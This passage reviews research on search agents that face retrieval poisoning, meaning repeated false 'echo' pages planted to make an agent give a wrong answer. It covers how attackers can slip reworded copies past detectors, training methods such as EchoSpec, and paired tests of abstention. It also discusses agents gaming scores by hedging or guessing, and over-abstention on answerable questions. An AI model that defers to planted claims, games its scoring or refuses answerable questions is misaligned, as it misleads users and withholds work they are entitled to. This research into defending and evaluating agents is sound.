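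Copies are easy to remove only when their wording is similar. A text-matching detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but when three language models each reworded 200 articles, it caught none of them. Even at a 92% detection rate, an attacker who posts ten lightly edited copies has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of getting at least one past the detector. A second detector compares names, dates and figures, and treats a report as a copy if less than 40% of these are new. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it recognised only 17% of pairs in which journalists had reworked the same source and added their own details.

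Even with a perfect detector, a search agent would still have to find the correct answer. One of Yang and colleagues' test questions asks what year the person for whom William Flannery was an architect entered the publishing business. The answer is 1887, but the echoes give 1890. Each search returns three passages, so eight echoes can easily fill the first page of results. Removing them leaves that page empty, and the agent still has to look further down the ranking or try a different query to find the article that states the answer.

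This happened in one recorded run. TrustRAG, a filter that groups similar passages and discards suspicious groups, removed the passages that repeated the false claim. That left nothing about the patron's start in publishing, and the untrained model stopped searching and abstained. Abstaining was better than answering 1890, but another search could have found the answer, so this was a false abstention. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) makes the general point that a research agent's report can faithfully summarise what the agent read and still differ from what the available evidence supports.

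### Six versions of the same collection

EchoSpec therefore trains the agent's search as well as its final answer. Each training question comes with the passage that states the answer and the articles that lead to it, and Yang and colleagues prepare up to six versions of the collection around it:

| Version | What the agent can find | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Ordinary Wikipedia | Original answer |
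| Evidence duplicated | Added paraphrases of the primary passage | Original answer |
| False claim injected | Added echoes of a wrong answer | Original answer |
| True claim injected | Added echoes of the right answer | Original answer |
| Evidence rewritten | Primary passage edited to give another answer | The new answer |
| Evidence deleted | No passage that gives the answer | Abstain |

The true and false echoes share their text, and only the answer differs, in both title and body. Without the true echoes, the agent could learn that a short, repeated, unsupported claim is always wrong, and it would then reject true claims for being popular. With them, the only reliable way to do well is to find the primary passage. (A simple classifier still told true echoes from false ones slightly better than chance, so some small clue remains, perhaps in the answers themselves.)

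Deleting the evidence takes some care, because a fact often appears in several places on Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues search for the question and its answer up to four times, hide any passages that still give the answer, and drop the question if they can't hide them all.

### Examples that search for the linking article

Untrained models seldom search past repeated false claims, so the warm start has to teach this habit before reinforcement learning can strengthen it. Yang and colleagues have a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model work through the questions with a prompt that includes a hint naming the chain of articles leading to the answer, and an instruction to search for people and things named in the question instead of candidate answers. The larger model needs this help because the repeated false claims otherwise overturn 63% of its correct answers.

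If a model given a hint searched for the patron's name straight away, a smaller model trained to imitate it would learn to guess names it has no way of knowing. Yang and colleagues therefore keep a run only if every article title that was in the hint but not the question appeared in a search result before the model searched for it. The model must also retrieve the primary passage and answer correctly or, where they deleted the evidence, abstain after at least three searches. They reject runs that mention the hint, and delete the hint from the runs they keep.

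Of 9,892 question-collection pairs, 3,582 yielded a usable run. The agent searched past repeated false claims in 940 of these runs and abstained in 246. The smaller model first learns to imitate these runs and then trains with reinforcement learning.

### One question, three collections

The reward described earlier gives 1 point for a right answer backed by the primary passage or for abstaining when the evidence is gone. A right answer without the passage earns 0.25, a false abstention 0 and a wrong answer −0.1. Yang and colleagues add a bonus of 0.3 for retrieving the primary passage and up to 0.15 for retrieving the linking articles. Because the agent keeps the bonus whether it answers or abstains, the bonus encourages searching without changing when abstaining scores higher than answering.

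For the Flannery question, the linking article is the one on Flannery, which names William Randolph Hearst as his patron, and the primary passage is in the article on Hearst.

| What the agent does | False claim injected | True claim injected | Evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds neither article and answers | −0.1 (says 1890) | 0.25 (says 1887) | −0.1 (guesses 1890) |
| Finds neither article and abstains | 0 | 0 | 1 |
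| Finds the Flannery article and abstains | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Finds both articles and answers 1887 | 1.45 | 1.45 | Not possible |

When the collection contained the false claim, Search-R1 searched once for Flannery, got three repetitions of the claim and answered 1890. The trained agent's first search also returned repetitions, along with the article on Flannery. Its second search was for a biography of Hearst, and its third, for Hearst's entry into publishing, returned the sentence that gives 1887.

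With the true claim injected, an agent that stops at the first document repeating it gets the right year, but only by luck, because it cannot tell this collection from the previous one. The reward is therefore lower, at 0.25. With the evidence deleted, the same search for Hearst finds no evidence, and the agent should abstain.

When the evidence has been deleted, an agent earns 1 point for abstaining immediately and only 1.15 for abstaining after a proper search, so the reward gives it little incentive to search first. But an agent that always abstained would average only about 0.125 points, because half of its training attempts use the unchanged collection and only a quarter of the others have the evidence deleted.

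### Results with eight echoes

Yang and colleagues compared EchoSpec with published agents, other ways of training Qwen2.5-7B, and defences that need no training. In this table, "found the evidence" and "correct" are shares of all 1,114 questions.

| Agent | Deference | Found the evidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Untrained, with provenance gate | 59.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
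| Untrained, with debate between copies of the model | 48.4% | 7.0% | 2.8% |
| Untrained, with TrustRAG | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| Search-R1 | 69.1% | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| AWA-RL | 58.6% | 19.8% | 6.0% |
| AutoRefine (Base), another published agent | 59.8% | 18.1% | 12.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward, same training questions | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% |

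EchoSpec's deference, averaged over three training runs, is 28.9%, compared with 58.6–72.9% for the seven published agents. Single runs gave similar results with a smaller Qwen model (30.4%) and with Llama-3.1-8B (30.6%).

The provenance gate made no difference here, probably because Yang and colleagues' echoes don't share a template for it to detect. Debate reduced deference somewhat, but mainly because the system rarely answered. It abstained on 76% of questions even with the clean collection.

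TrustRAG alone had lower deference than EchoSpec, 22.8% against 28.9%. If the only aim is to stop an agent from repeating a planted claim, a filter may be the better choice, and it needs no training. But with the filter, the agent answered only 9.4% of questions correctly. The filter also removes correct copies. In one of the two test sets, eight true echoes raised the untrained model's accuracy to 51.7% without TrustRAG and 25.1% with it. The filter and the training work well together because they fix different parts of the problem.

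Removing duplicates before the search engine chooses its top three passages helps in a different way, because lower-ranked documents move up. Combined with EchoSpec, this raised the share of questions on which the agent found the evidence from 25.8% to 36.2%, the highest in the comparison, while deference stayed at 28.7%.

Even so, 16.7% is a low score. The agent answers 27.3% of questions correctly without echoes, so eight false pages reduce its correct answers by more than a third. On about three questions in four, it never reaches the evidence. It also did slightly worse than Search-R1 on ordinary questions, answering 34.9% correctly across seven standard question sets, compared with 38.4%. When it did give an answer, though, it was right more often (47.1% against 38.4%).

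### Which parts of the training matter

Yang and colleagues repeated the training with one part missing at a time.

| Version | Deference | Found the evidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| Warm start only, no reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only, no warm start | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% |
| Warm-start runs from the 7B model itself | 51.5% | 23.5% | 11.4% |
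| No penalty for wrong answers | 29.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% |
| Full credit for answers without the evidence | 31.1% | 26.5% | 16.9% |
| No bonus for finding the evidence | 29.1% | 26.2% | 15.8% |

The warm start matters most. Without it, reinforcement learning left the agent worse than the untrained model on deference. The quality of the examples also matters. Most of the benefit was lost when the examples were runs from the 7-billion-parameter model, produced with the same kind of hint, though having fewer of them (2,537) may explain part of the difference.

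Removing any of the parts of the reward tested in the last three rows made no measurable difference to deference on false echoes. Those rows come from single training runs, and the full method's matching run had a deference of 32.4%. Yang and colleagues argue that each part helps elsewhere. With full credit given without the evidence, the agent found the evidence among *true* echoes on 26.3% of questions, down from 31.3%. This is the expected effect, but it also comes from one run. The penalty for wrong answers had a clearer effect. Without it, the agent abstained on 20.6% of questions with deleted evidence, compared with 39.6% in the matching run.

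More searching alone does not replace the training. Search-R1 still made only about two searches when faced with eight echoes, even after its limit was raised from four searches to eight. When Yang and colleagues forced it to make at least three searches and hid passages it had already seen, it found the evidence on 29.5% of questions, more often than EchoSpec, but its deference was still 55.5% and it answered only 11.0% correctly.

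So finding the evidence can't be the whole explanation, even if the split in the audit suggests it is. Yang and colleagues say that agents without their training use the extra searches to confirm the false answer, and accept the answer in the eight echoes even after retrieving the evidence. One question asks who wrote a song by the performer of *The Story*. The correct answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the echoes name Tim Hanseroth. Search-R1 used its second search to look up "Tim Hanseroth", found that he does write songs for the singer Brandi Carlile, and took this as confirmation. EchoSpec's agent first established that Carlile was the performer and then looked up the song.

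EchoSpec also depends partly on how the echoes are written. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the training echoes, also wrote the echoes in one test set, and Phi-4, a model from a different family, wrote those in the other. After training, the 7-billion-parameter agent's deference was 19.0% on the Qwen3-32B set and 38.8% on the Phi-4 set. The two sets have different questions, but that explains little of the gap, since the untrained model's rates were close (57.1% and 60.5%).

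The agent found the evidence about as often in both sets, and the results differed mostly in what it did when it hadn't found the evidence. It gave the false answer 57.0% of the time with the unfamiliar echoes, compared with 31.9% with the familiar ones, and abstained 15.2% of the time, compared with 30.6%. Because true and false echoes shared their wording in training, the agent couldn't have learned that a certain style means a claim is false. But it could have learned that Qwen3's style means a claim has no support, which is a good reason to abstain only as long as Qwen3 writes the echoes.

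## Testing whether an agent abstains for the right reason

A high abstention rate on a test made up only of questions with bad evidence proves little, because an agent that always abstains gets a perfect score. When Yang and colleagues deleted the evidence for questions, the debate method abstained on 84.4% of them, the highest rate among the systems they compared and more than twice EchoSpec's rate with the same Qwen model. But it also abstained on 76% of questions when the evidence was in place.

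### The same question with and without its evidence

A paired test gives an agent each question twice, once with sound evidence and once with spoiled evidence, and compares the two abstention rates. The gap between the rates is zero for an agent that always abstains, never abstains or decides by coin toss. The debate method's gap is about 8 percentage points.

Using the same questions in both conditions also prevents a model from scoring well just by recognising which dataset a question comes from, as was possible in Mishra and colleagues' test. (NAQD-Env's check that an agent leaves sound actions alone guards against indiscriminate caution in a similar way.)

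After EchoSpec training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 37.6% of questions with the evidence deleted and 27.8% with it intact, a gap of 9.8 points. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 52.5% and 25.0%, a gap of 27.5 points, though that result comes from a single training run. The models that Yang and colleagues examined before developing their method had gaps of 5–10 points, so the training did little to improve Qwen's ability to distinguish the two cases. It clearly helped Llama, whose gap before training was at most 5 points because it abstained on only 5.0% of the deleted-evidence questions.

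When the evidence is intact, the trained Qwen agent answers only 27.3% of questions correctly, often because it never finds the passage it needs. Abstaining is then understandable, though it still counts as false abstention. Evaluators can separate these search failures from bad decisions to abstain by checking whether the agent had retrieved the primary evidence before it abstained.

The gap is also a net figure. Deleting the evidence produced 98 more abstentions per 1,000 questions from the Qwen agent. At least 98 of every 1,000 questions must have switched from an answer to an abstention, but as many as 376 could have if many others switched from an abstention to an answer. Evaluators therefore need to report each question's outcome with and without the evidence, as well as the two abstention rates.

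### What a gap of ten points means for a user

A user sees one response and doesn't know whether the evidence exists. If it is missing for 100 out of 1,000 questions, the Qwen agent will abstain on about 38 of those 100 and on about 250 of the other 900. Only 13% of its abstentions will therefore involve missing evidence, compared with 10% of all questions. For the Llama agent, the share of abstentions is 19%.

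If the evidence is missing for half of the questions, the share rises to 57% for Qwen and 68% for Llama. But in that case, the evidence is still missing for 46% of the questions the Qwen agent answers and 39% of those the Llama agent answers.

### Removing papers from a working collection

*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant called Munin that searches a research group's collection of papers. Munin uses existing open models without further training and relies on the surrounding program to encourage abstention. The tool that reads papers must quote a sentence that supports its answer or report that it found none. The model then decides whether to answer.

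The first test set contains 100 requests about papers that don't exist. Eighty give an invented DOI, and the other 20 describe a paper by its title and claim. Munin can search the web but should still decline to discuss the paper. It did so in 98% of cases with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 100% with Qwen3.8-27B and at least 72% with gpt-oss-20b. None of the 300 responses cited a paper from the local collection in place of the invented one. A program can check for this substitution by comparing DOIs, without a human or model judge. However, the set includes no real papers, so a system that declined every request would also score 100%.

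The second test set has 50 questions that each depend on a single paper. Munin answers each one twice, once with its normal index and once with a copy of the index that lacks the 49 source papers.

| Model | Abstained, paper present | Abstained, paper removed | Correct, paper present | Correct, paper removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 30% | 86% | 64% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 92% | 54% | 4% |
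| gpt-oss-20b | 34% | 80% | 40% | 4% |

The gaps are 46–56 points, far larger than EchoSpec's, though the comparison is loose because the questions, models and search tools all differ. With the papers in place, Qwen3.8 answered 27 questions correctly. Without the papers, it abstained on 24 of those 27, still answered two correctly and got one wrong.

The wider gap mainly makes Munin's answers a more reliable sign that the evidence is available. If the evidence is missing for half of the questions, 69% of Munin's abstentions with Qwen3.8 involve missing evidence, about the same as for EchoSpec's Llama agent. But the evidence is missing for only 12% of the questions Munin answers, compared with 39% for the Llama agent. Munin seldom answers when the paper is missing, but it also often abstains when the paper is available.

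Many of those false abstentions probably come from failed searches. On a larger set of 199 questions whose source papers were all in the collection, Munin with Qwen3.8 abstained on 27.6% without web access and 7.5% with it. With web access, it correctly answered 41 of the 55 questions it had abstained on without it.

Before every run, Fischer and colleagues check that all 49 papers are in the normal index and that none are in the copy. If a paper remained in the copy, Munin could find it and answer correctly, and the test would count that as a failure to abstain. If a paper were missing from the normal index, abstaining would be right in both conditions and the gap would shrink. For a while, the removal procedure didn't cover Munin's index of short extracts from papers, which the developers had added after writing the procedure. The test also has to block web access, because Munin could otherwise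 find the deleted papers online.

Removing a paper also doesn't delete it from the model's memory. With no documents or tools, Qwen3.8 answered 38.7% of the 199 questions correctly, whether from memory or by guessing. Munin's 4% with the papers removed therefore suggests that it withholds many answers the model would have got right. That suits a research group that wants a source for every answer, but the test counts these abstentions simply as successes.

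### Changing the evidence

An agent that abstained whenever its documents changed would pass a test that only deletes evidence. The evaluator therefore also needs to make changes that should not affect the agent's response, and others that should lead it to a different answer.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) include all three kinds in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*. Their training method returns to a saved point in a search, tries a different action from there, and compares the final scores to estimate how much the original action contributed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with it using eight random seeds and tested each model on 300 pairs of original and edited evidence for each type of edit. None of the edits appeared in training. The table compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning under the same limits on unsupported claims.

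| Edit | Correct response | Ordinary training | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Keep the answer | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| Add an irrelevant fact | Keep the answer | 91.0% | 93.8% |
| Delete supporting evidence | Use other evidence or say there isn't enough | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Change a relation | Follow the new text | 58.8% | 69.4% |
| Change the scope, such as "none" to "not all" | Follow the new text | 50.6% | 62.3% |
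| Change a value | Follow the new text | 61.0% | 71.0% |

In one invented example, the evidence is that Mara Lin founded Cedar Museum and was born in Bellhaven. The question is where the museum's founder was born. After her birthplace was removed from the evidence, a model trained with a competing method still answered Bellhaven. The model trained with replay named the founder and reported that the evidence did not include her birthplace.

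The models usually keep an answer when they should, but even with the better training they fail to withdraw an answer in about a quarter of the deletion cases. The better training scores slightly higher than C3, another replay method (74.8% against 73.2% on deletions). A model could also pass the deletion test by abstaining on both the original and the edited evidence, because the rule, as Meng and colleagues describe it, concerns only the response to the edited evidence.

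These models abstain even though the basic reward doesn't encourage it. The reward is 1 for a correct answer with complete evidence and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. But training also subtracts from the reward when the agent makes more unsupported claims than a set limit allows, which works much like a penalty for wrong answers.

EchoSpec's rewritten-evidence questions are another test of this kind. The trained Qwen agent gave the new answer on 13.5% and 16.9% of questions in the two test sets, compared with 25.9% and 28.6% correct on the unaltered collection. AutoRefine (Base), which never abstained in this test, gave the new answer more often, on 20.1% and 23.1% of questions. Yang and colleagues say their agent sometimes abstains when the rewritten passage contradicts what the model remembers. The test counts this as an error, although on the live web abstaining could be sensible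 when a page looks suspicious.

### AbstentionBench and newer models

AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of 20 datasets, mainly tests whether a model recognises a problem with the question. Fischer and colleagues describe it as having over 35,000 questions that rest on a false premise, are too vague, or ask for something nobody knows. A search agent also has to notice when the evidence no longer supports an answer to a good question. RefusalBench comes closer to testing this because it alters the passage instead of the question. It uses six kinds of alteration, such as removing the key fact or adding a contradiction, each at three levels of severity. AgentAbstain, from 2026, tests agents that use tools on paired tasks.

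AbstentionBench found that training models to reason more worsened their abstention by about 24%, which Fischer and colleagues consider its most useful finding. This result is from 2025 and may not hold for current models.

Their own tests give a little evidence on newer models. Without documents or tools, Qwen3.6 abstained on 22.6% of the 199 questions and the newer Qwen3.8 on 4.0%, while precision fell from 45.9% to 40.3%. Within Munin, the two models abstained about equally often. They also differ in size and design, so this doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that a newer model isn't necessarily more cautious.

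### Prompts that permit abstention

An agent's abstention rate can depend more on its prompt than on the evidence. With its own prompt, Search-R1 abstained on 0.2% of the questions whose evidence had been deleted. A prompt that permitted abstaining raised this to more than a third, but the abstention rates with deleted and intact evidence differed by only 6.4 percentage points.

A fair comparison gives every agent the same permission to abstain, and reports results with the agents' own prompts separately, since those are closer to what users will get. A prompt that demands an answer can show whether the agent would have been right on the questions where it abstained, and so how many correct answers it lost by abstaining.

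Retrieved documents can also make a model less likely to answer. When Fischer and colleagues put five search results in the prompt and allowed no further searching, Qwen3.8's abstention rate rose from 4.0% to 49.8%, and its accuracy fell from 38.7% to 21.1%. The source papers were all in the collection, but the five results often didn't include the right one, so abstaining was reasonable given what the model was shown.

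### Hedges, partial answers and silence

All these rates depend on what counts as abstaining. Yang and colleagues look for the word "ABSTAIN" or phrases such as "insufficient information". For one question, they deleted the evidence about which nickname the American football player Colin Kaepernick preferred as a child. Search-R1 searched three times and then hedged without using a recognised phrase, so they counted its response as a wrong answer.

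Whether hedged answers count as abstentions can change the result of a paired test. Suppose an agent abstains on 40% of questions and hedges on another 20% when the evidence is deleted, but abstains on 30% and hedges on another 5% when the evidence is intact. The gap between its two abstention rates is 10 points if hedges count as answers and 25 points if they count as abstentions. But if every hedge counts as an abstention, an agent can avoid penalties by adding "this may be wrong" to all its guesses.

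One solution is to have the agent state the probability that its answer is correct, then deduct the square of the error from its score. An agent that is right 80% of the time loses an average of 0.16 points per question if it always says 80%, about 0.20 if it always says 99%, and 0.25 if it always says 50%. The agent therefore scores best by reporting its confidence honestly, and hedging on every question loses more points than overconfidence does. This method requires the agent to give a definite answer along with its probability.

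Partial answers are harder to score. Suppose an agent responds, "Melvatine prevents second strokes, but I found no trial in people with diabetes." It has answered the question for stroke patients in general and abstained for those with diabetes. If the user asked about people with diabetes, a scorer that reads only the first half will mark a sound abstention as a wrong answer. The evaluator can avoid this by splitting the response into claims and deciding for each one whether the agent should have answered or abstained.

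A run that ends without an answer can also be mistaken for an abstention. On the invented papers, gpt-oss-20b ended 20 of 100 runs without a final message. Counting those as abstentions would raise its score from 72% to 92%, but a user who gets a blank page doesn't learn that the paper is missing. AWA-RL recorded no explicit abstentions on EchoSpec's deleted-evidence questions, but 59.6% of its runs ended with a request for a fifth search, one over the limit. Those runs weren't confident errors, but raising the limit to eight searches brought abstention to only about 0.5%, so one more search would rarely have led the agent to abstain.

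### When the judge is wrong

Evaluators often use a language model to judge free-text responses, and its accuracy can vary with the kind of text. Fischer and colleagues use a small model to decide whether retrieved passages support an answer's claims. In a check against human labels, it correctly distinguished sound responses from faulty ones in 95% of comparisons on question answering, but in only 71–72% on two other kinds of text. It also compares each claim with one passage at a time, so it counts a claim that needs two passages together as unsupported, even when the claim is part of a correct answer to a multi-step question.

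A judge also needs the same evidence the agent had. In an earlier evaluation of Munin, the logs left out passages from two stages of the search. Across two models and three runs, the judge found no improvement in how well the answers were supported. With complete logs, 54.0% of Qwen3.8's claims were supported when it used Munin, compared with 28.2% when it received five search results. Repeating the evaluation had not exposed the error because every run had the same faulty logs.

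In a paired test, a judge that has the same error rates in both conditions will usually shrink the gap. If it misses 10% of abstentions and mistakes 5% of answers for abstentions, a true gap of 9.8 points will appear as 8.3. Error rates that differ between the conditions are a more serious problem. Suppose an agent never abstains but adds more caveats when the evidence is missing, and the judge mistakes 15% of those answers for abstentions, compared with 5% of the others. The test will show a 10-point gap when the true gap is zero. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions from each condition separately.

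## Transfer from simulated to live retrieval

A paired test works because the evaluator controls the documents and therefore knows whether the agent should answer. Developers train abstention in the same kind of controlled collection, usually a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but many users will want an agent that searches the live web. Both search skill and abstention on bad evidence would have to transfer to that setting, and one could transfer without the other. Several studies have tested the transfer of search skill, with mostly encouraging results, but there is much less evidence on abstention.

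### Learning to search without the web

Developers can save money by simulating retrieval. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SearchGym* that one pass through 30,000 training questions, with eight attempts per question and three searches per attempt, requires 720,000 calls to a commercial search service and costs over $500.

The cheapest simulation has no search engine at all. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, trained models to write a query and then write the search results themselves, from memory. The reward depended on the final answer and the format. At test time, the researchers replaced these invented results with real ones from Google Search or a local collection. The table shows average accuracy on six question sets, counting only exact matches with the reference answer:

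| Model | Invented results only | Up to three real results | All results real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2% | 41.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2% | 47.9% | 46.8% |

Three models improved. Llama-3.1-8B, which had done best from memory, got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that real search results may differ too much from the ones it writes for itself. They had also edited the real results to remove patterns that never occurred in training, which made transfer easier even for the models that improved. Because they don't separate Google from the local collection, the table is only weak evidence about the live web.

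SearchGym runs a search engine over an invented world of about 3,600 fictional people, places and organisations, each with its own page, and includes over 41,000 questions about them. Zhang, He and colleagues kept a link between two pages only if at least 5 of 15 trial queries retrieved the second page, so an agent can follow every remaining link by searching. Searches return short excerpts, and the agent has to decide whether to open a full page.

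They then tested the agent on the live web with two sets of difficult research questions, GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch. They counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. They compared the agent with two versions of ASearcher, which other researchers had trained. All three agents in the table use Qwen2.5-7B.

| Agent | GAIA | xbench | Searches per question | Pages opened per question |
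|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher, trained on local documents | 26.2% | 43.0% | 7.03 | 0.03 |
| ASearcher, trained on the web | 38.8% | 32.0% | 5.92 | 0.07 |
| SearchGym | 42.7% | 49.0% | 3.71 | 0.90 |

The test used 103 GAIA questions, so the lead over the web-trained agent on GAIA is only four questions. The difference in opened pages is much larger. This matters for judging sources because a date or retraction notice may be on the full page but not in the excerpt.

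The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simulation, because the agents also trained on different questions in a different order. SearchGym starts with easier tasks and adds harder ones later. When Zhang, He and colleagues mixed all the tasks from the start, the GAIA score fell to 34.0%, below the web-trained agent's, although the xbench score stayed at 48.0%.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *ProMMSearchAgent*. Their agent answers questions about images, which can mean recognising a landmark in a photograph and then looking up when it opened. They trained one version with a local copy of Wikipedia and another with live Google results, and kept the other settings the same. After one pass through the training data, the locally trained version averaged 48.8% accuracy across five question sets, and the live-trained version scored 1.9 points higher. Local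 search calls took about a thirteenth as long as live ones. Longer training could widen or close the accuracy gap. Image search used stored results throughout, so only the text search was ever live.

Yan and colleagues also took 246 questions on which the trained agent had run a text search and sent the same queries to Google and the local search tool. The agent got 64.1% right with Google's results and 56.1% with the local ones. They regard this as proof that it learned to search in a way that doesn't depend on the search engine. A simpler possible explanation is that Google finds pages that a copy of Wikipedia doesn't contain.

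Developers can also use a language model to simulate the search engine. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions to simulate seven kinds of environment, including web search. The developer can instruct the simulator to leave the answer out of the search results, or to return only part of it so that the agent has to take further steps. The team reports that training against these obstacles produced better agents than training in real environments alone.

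A simulator of this kind could help teach abstention. If it omits the answer from the excerpts but includes it on a full page, the agent should open the page. If it omits the answer everywhere, the agent should abstain. The developer would have to check that the simulator follows these instructions consistently, because one sentence containing the answer in the wrong place would make the label wrong.

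### Why accuracy says little about abstention

All four projects judge success by whether agents answer or complete tasks correctly, and the three whose rewards are described above give agents little or no reason to abstain. In SearchGym, every training question has an answer the agent can find, so abstaining is always a mistake. SSRL gives a correctly formatted wrong answer 0.1 points, and an abstention can earn no more than that. During training, its agent also reads only documents it wrote itself, so it has no chance to learn that a source may be unreliable.

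Scoring an agent on the best of four attempts rewards guessing, because wrong answers carry no penalty. If an agent has a 20% chance of being right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve the question with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. An equally capable agent that abstained whenever its confidence was only 20% would get no credit for those questions.

ProMMSearchAgent comes closest to training something like abstention, because its reward covers the decision whether to search. Yan and colleagues use "abstain" to mean answering without searching. Before training, they had the original model try each question eight times without tools. If it failed every time, they labelled the question as needing a search. During training, the agent earned 0.7 points for a right answer, 0.2 if its decision whether to search matched the label, and 0.1 for correct formatting.

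The trained agent searched on 74.7% of questions in SimpleVQA, a set of factual questions about images, and on 94.0% in LiveVQA, which is based on recent news. It remained somewhat selective with live text search, but this selectivity depended on having its own reward. When Yan and colleagues removed that 0.2-point reward, the agent searched on at least 99% of questions in all five sets, while its average accuracy barely changed (52.6% compared with 52.8%). A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference, and could also miss a loss of abstention when an agent moves to the live web.

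The same reward doesn't teach the agent what to do when a search fails. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the local collection can't answer many of the complex questions. Those questions could be used to teach abstention, but an agent that searches properly earns 0.3 points whether it then abstains or answers wrongly. Guessing is the better choice because a guess might be right.

### EchoSpec with other search engines

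No study described so far has both trained search agents to abstain and tested them on the live web. GopherCite declined some questions while using Google Search, but nobody checked whether there was enough evidence to answer them.

Yang and colleagues tested a smaller change. They had trained EchoSpec's agent, which learns to look past repeated false claims, with a search engine called e5. It converts text into vectors and matches passages by meaning. They then ran the same agent, without retraining, on BGE, another engine of that kind, and on BM25, which matches words. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three training runs:

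| Search engine | Deference, eight echoes | Found the evidence, eight echoes | Correct, unaltered collection | Abstained, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5 (used in training) | 28.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% | 37.6% |
| BGE | 29.4% | 26.0% | 26.9% | 36.3% |
| BM25 | 25.1% | 22.5% | 23.5% | 34.3% |

The agent's behaviour changed little, even with BM25, which ranks passages quite differently. The TrustRAG filter was less stable. When it was added to the untrained model, deference rose from 22.8% with e5 to 33.4% with BM25. A defence that needs no training can therefore still work better with one search engine than another.

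All three engines searched the same Wikipedia passages, so the test doesn't show how the agent handles unfamiliar kinds of page. Yang and colleagues also don't give the abstention rate with intact evidence for BGE or BM25, so we can't tell whether the agent could still distinguish deleted evidence from intact evidence with those engines. For example, the Llama version abstained on 60.1% of the deleted-evidence questions with BM25, up from 52.5% with e5. But BM25 also found less for it when the evidence was there, so it may have abstained more on all questions.

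The deletion may have been less complete for the other engines. Yang and colleagues describe looking for surviving copies of the answer in e5's top 30 results. A passage containing the answer that e5 ranked 500th could have stayed in the collection, and BM25 might rank it first. An agent that found it and answered correctly would lower the abstention rate without making a mistake.

Unlike a typical web search engine, EchoSpec's search tool also never returns the same passage twice in one run. When Yang and colleagues switched this feature off at test time, deference with e5 rose to 31.6% and the agent found the evidence on 22.5% of questions. A developer could imitate the feature on the web by filtering out addresses the agent has already seen, but that would not remove copies of the same text at other addresses.

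Some evidence suggests that EchoSpec's abstention carries over to other questions. On seven standard question sets with unaltered Wikipedia, its Qwen agent answered 74.2% of questions and abstained on the rest. Search-R1 was right on 43.6% of the questions that EchoSpec's agent answered, but on only 22.1% of those it didn't. EchoSpec's agent therefore tended to abstain where another agent would probably have been wrong. This shows that it can tell to some extent which questions are hard for search agents, but not that it can tell which sources are unsound.

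Changing who wrote the false documents mattered more than changing the search engine. When an unfamiliar model wrote the echoes, the agent abstained only half as often after missing the evidence. The live web contains text by many people and models, so this result is more worrying for live use than anything in the table.

### AWA-RL's weights in a different setup

AWA-RL, which rewards an agent more for abstaining on questions it usually gets wrong, provides a second test of transfer. The released model never explicitly abstained on Yang and colleagues' deleted-evidence questions, and most runs ended with the agent requesting one more search than allowed. The agent answered 26.8% of the questions incorrectly and reached a length limit on 13.6%.

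Raising the search limit hardly helped, and the type of question can't fully explain the low abstention rate either. Yang and colleagues also ran the agent on standard question sets, where it abstained on 0.2–1.1% of questions. Those sets include HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, on which AWA-RL's developers had reported abstention rates of about 10–34% for their best warm-started agent. Deleted evidence may have made matters worse, since AWA-RL's training never included it, but the agent rarely abstained even on these familiar question sets.

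The prompt is a more likely cause, since Search-R1 abstained far more often with a prompt that permitted it. Yang and colleagues tested AWA-RL in what they call its native format, and they report no run with that kind of prompt. If the native prompt did not offer abstention in the way the training prompt had, the agent might never have tried it.

The released weights might also come from a version that seldom abstains. AWA-RL's developers trained many versions, and the one that received no reward for abstaining abstained on only 1.2% of questions, close to the rate Yang and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues don't identify which version they tested.

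Something else was probably different too, because AWA-RL's developers reported an accuracy of around 39% on MuSiQue, but Yang and colleagues measured 15.9%. Stricter scoring could explain part of this gap, as could a different search engine or a different way of passing documents to the agent. An agent that runs out of searches or output length more often than it did in training will also have fewer chances to abstain.

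One way to find the cause is to run the released weights with the developers' own prompt, search tool and questions. If the agent then abstains as often as they reported, changing one component at a time would show which change stops it from abstaining. If it still hardly ever abstains, the problem is probably the weights.

The agent was still searching Wikipedia, so these results are not evidence about the live web. But moving an agent to the web changes the prompt, the search tool and the format of the results all at once. The AWA-RL result is a reason to measure abstention again after each change.

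### What an agent meets on the live web

A web search engine may return different pages for the same query from one day to the next, while a fixed collection always returns the same passages. If an agent answers the melvatine question on Monday and abstains on Tuesday, the evidence may have disappeared, or the trial report may just have moved from third to thirtieth in the search results.

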